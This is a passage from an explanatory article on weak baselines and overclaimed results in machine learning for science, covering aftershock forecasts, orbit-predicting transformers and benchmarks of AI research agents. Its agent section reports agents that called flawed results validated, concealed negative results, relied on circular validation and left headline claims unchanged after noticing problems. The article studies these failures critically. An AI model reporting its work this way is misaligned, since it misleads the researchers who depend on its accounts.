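Both quantities are in metres. The probability is 50% about 24 kilometres from the rupture when the slip is one metre, and about 49 kilometres from it when the slip is four metres. The training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, so a 50% probability here is not a real-world chance. In the test data, only 5.4% of the cells given a probability above 50% had aftershocks, and the figure was the same for the deep network.

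The baseline showed that Coulomb stress had been too easy a comparison and that the network's thousands of extra parameters did not improve accuracy. It did not show that the network's forecasts were wrong. DeVries and colleagues had found that simple stress measures explained most of the network's result. Mignan and Broccardo point out that largely the same group had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 with such measures in 2017.

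The data scientist Rajiv Shah reported a problem that a baseline can't settle. His *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019) said that the study had a data leak and that the network scored much higher on the test data than on the training data. The higher test score is suspicious, though a test set of easier earthquakes could also produce it. *Nature* declined to correct the paper, on the grounds that its authors wanted insight into the natural world and were not concerned with "details of the algorithm design". This defence has some force, because the finding that other stress measures beat Coulomb stress doesn't depend on the network. But in making it, *Nature* also conceded that the deep learning in the headline was irrelevant.

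### A slow opponent

A comparison can also mislead when the other method is needlessly slow. In 2019, headlines reported that a neural network had solved the three-body problem 100 million times faster than existing methods. The problem is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity, and it has no simple general formula. *Newton vs the machine* (2019) describes a network trained on trajectories from conventional simulation and compares it with a solver called Brutus, which the paper calls laborious.

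Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis objected in Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019) that the study covered only three equal masses starting from rest. That case has two degrees of freedom, whereas the general problem has ten. The network was interpolating between 10,000 simulated starting positions. That many points make a 100 by 100 grid in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions they would give only about 2.5 points along each axis, so success on the small problem is weak evidence of success on the large one.

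Marcus and Davis also argued that no algorithm can predict a chaotic system over the long term. This is true of real stars, because nobody knows their exact positions, but not of a simulation with an exact starting point. Brutus can follow such a trajectory by computing with enough precision, which makes it slow.

Their last objection was to the speed claim. Jonathan Goodman, a mathematician at New York University, told them that modern adaptive methods could compute these trajectories much faster than the timings in the paper. They report no timings of their own, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown. Still, a network with reasonable accuracy should be timed against a conventional solver set to the same accuracy, not against Brutus, which was built for a different purpose.

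### How common are weak baselines?

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-related partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary in space and time. Each article compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 76 that claimed to beat the standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

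McGreivy and Hakim judged each article by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver could also run hundreds of times faster on a coarser, less accurate setting. The standard method had to be an efficient one for the problem. When they were unsure whether an article met a rule, they counted the rule as met. They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won in seven.

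*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies programs that decide where to put material in a structure to make it as stiff as possible. The published timings for one such program on a fine grid implied a 134-fold speed-up.

| Comparison with the classical code | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Published timings | 134 |
| Both original programs on the same computer | 78.6 |
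| An efficient version of the same classical algorithm | 18.6 |
| The efficient version, stopped once its design was as stiff | 3.5 |

The last row shows the classical code at its best, because Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after seeing the runs. The learned program was still faster, but only by a small factor. They also had language models check 28 speed claims from a random sample of articles, and the models found 8 with no evidence that the designs were equally good. Yang and Wang counted 11 when they read the articles themselves. This share is lower than the 79% for fluids, but it counts failures on only one of the two rules.

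The survey *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (November 2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed reported at least one result significantly worse than another paper had already published for the same method. One such result is enough to count a paper, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the main claims were wrong.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tried a remedy. They gave an AI model, Claude Opus 5, the data from 36 prediction tasks in studies from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals, and asked it to write a reasonable baseline for each. They scored the results by

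strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (deep network's score − trivial score)

where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always giving the most common answer. If that rule gets 50%, the baseline 88% and the network 90%, the strength is 0.95. The median across the tasks was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 the baseline matched or beat the published network.

Not all of these baselines were simple, since about 30% of the scripts used PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks. For most tasks, the agent could also read the score it had to match, though not the test answers. The study is better evidence that many published networks are easy to match than that a two-parameter formula could match them. It also shows that the check now takes little computing, since each attempt had half an hour of running time on an ordinary processor.

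### A model that predicted orbits and got gravity wrong

A model can pass the baseline check and still have a wrong account of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet would stay put.

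In the 17th century Johannes Kepler could forecast the planets well by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler's laws do, had also learned Newton's law.

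They trained the finished model further on examples of the correct force and had it predict the force at other points. They then ran a computer search for a formula that fit the predictions, a method called symbolic regression. They did this five times, each with a different sample of solar systems.

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
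| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. If the planets had been real and the law of gravity unknown, a team with only the first sample might have announced a new law based on a model that had predicted very well.

Several controls ruled that out. Vafa and colleagues had generated the orbits from Newton's law, so they knew which law the search should find. They also gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, then ran the same formula search on its predictions. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the search and the data were good enough to find it. This control doesn't show that a transformer could have learned the law from positions alone, which is a harder task.

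The formulas also differed between samples. All five came from the same retrained model, so they can't all describe it, and a real law would not change with the choice of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that no short formula described the model's predictions, and the search returned whatever happened to fit each sample.

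One remaining possibility was that the data might have hidden part of the law, because the sun in the simulated systems was far heavier than the planets and hardly moved. The team therefore trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search returned m₁ ÷ e^r, which is also wrong.

The formula search looks only at force, so the team also built a more general test, which it calls an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends towards when it has few examples. The team retrained copies of the orbit model on 100 small datasets, each with a different made-up quantity calculated from the planets' true state (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities). For any two moments, i and j, it then calculated

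similarity = −average of (prediction for i − prediction for j)²

over the 100 copies. If the model relied on the Newtonian state, two moments with nearly the same state should get nearly the same predictions from every copy. In fact the copies often gave different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

The probe's main limitation, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to specify the candidate theory in advance. It can show that a model doesn't use Newton's state, but not what the model uses instead. They had a partial answer for the board game Othello. Models that nearly always predicted legal moves had kept little information beyond what the next move required, so they often reconstructed a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

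The follow-up *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for what an orbit model learns in place of Newton's law. It traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team had encoded positions. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on plain coordinates. When a model was given 100 past positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, they encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999.

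The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given only two positions has every term on the right-hand side of the equation except the acceleration, so it must compute the acceleration to predict well. People restricted the input this way because they already knew Newton's theory, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Models given a longer history made better forecasts, so a researcher who chose by accuracy would have picked a model that had learned ellipses.

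A model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have learned something true about orbits. It is fair to call the five formulas nonsense, but that may not be true of everything inside the model.

### AI agents as investigators

AI agents now run many of these checks and must also decide what a strange result means. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) is a benchmark for this. An agent receives an unfamiliar simulated system, such as an ecosystem with hidden resources, and chooses experiments within a limited budget. It then proposes equations, and a separate program estimates their coefficients. The benchmark scores only how well the final equations predict experiments the agent never saw.

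In one task, three agents did not declare which variables stood for the four experimental settings, so their predictions ignored the settings. Claude tested a declaration on a minimal example with a known answer, found the problem and fixed it. Kimi attributed the problem to the fitter, and DeepSeek replaced its program with a formula it had derived by hand. Both then submitted constants that they described as validated. Claude's test took far less work than the other agents' explanations.

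This is a single anecdote, and basic mistakes explain few of the failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24. In 55% of the failed investigations, the agent had bought enough data for the fitter to succeed if given the right equations. Agents also tended to trust their error on the data they had bought, which could be misleading. DeepSeek revised one ecosystem model and cut its error on that data by 76%, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. Although agents were told that some measurements might be uninformative, 115 of 127 final models for systems with such measurements tried to predict at least one of them.

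*CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ran 250 experiments on 50 ideas about AI agents and flagged 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers who read the resulting papers accepted 13. One of the researchers then read the code and logs, repeated the experiments with more samples, and rejected 7 of those 13, leaving 6.

Of the rejected discoveries, three were effects that vanished with larger samples, six had baselines or models that were too simple, and two had major errors in the code. In one of these, the system reported that an agent did better when it verified its map of the environment. Neither that agent nor the one it was compared with used the map, and both picked actions at random. Two of the three outside reviewers had judged the work sound.

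Some effects could be expected to vanish, because the system flagged an idea if any of its five runs looked interesting. On average, about two of the five runs finished. If each finished run had a 5% chance of showing a false effect (a rate chosen for illustration), about 10% of the ideas, or five of the 50, would have been flagged by chance.

CodeScientist used a 2024 model, but studies of newer agents find similar behaviour. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports concealed negative results in 78.1% of the analyses it examined, and circular validation or shortcuts in 69.0%. The agents often recognised a problem and mentioned it in one section, but left the headline claim unchanged in another. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes agents that accepted results despite contradictory evidence. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a list of failure modes that includes "bug-as-insight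 reframing", a good name for the mistake discussed here.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes making an agent list several possible causes of a failed experiment and rank them before it changes anything. The paper reports that this rescued more failed experiments. Human researchers could do the same.

### Do researchers follow the checklists?

Researchers can work from several existing checklists. REFORMS, a set of consensus recommendations for science that uses machine learning, has 32 items on a study's goals, reproducibility, evaluation and the scope of its claims. Gundersen and colleagues list 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, and note that most leading AI conferences had introduced reproducibility checklists by 2023, but most journals had not. For speed claims, Yang and Wang ask authors to state the classical code, the hardware, the quality of the designs,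 what each timing includes, and the resources used to generate data and train the model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) offers a checklist for reviewers of studies that agents carried out.

There is little evidence on whether people follow such advice, and most of it is indirect. A 2018 survey cited by Gundersen and colleagues found that only 4% of AI studies shared their raw outcomes, such as the label a model gave to each test image, which outsiders need to inspect individual errors. But the survey predates most of the conference checklists, so it can't show whether they helped. Reviews of topology optimization had already recommended comparisons at equal quality, yet more than a quarter of the speed claims that Yang and Wang examined gave no evidence of equal quality. CodeScientist often failed to follow good practice even when instructed to.

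A checklist also shows more easily that a check was done than that it was done well. For example, both the three-body study and the aftershock study could have ticked a box for "compared with a baseline".

Making the right comparison easy to find may work better. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* found that outdated results were less common on a group of benchmarks whose maintainers keep a public table of the best scores. They were also less common on a newer benchmark, which may have fewer old results to overlook, so the table may not fully explain the difference.
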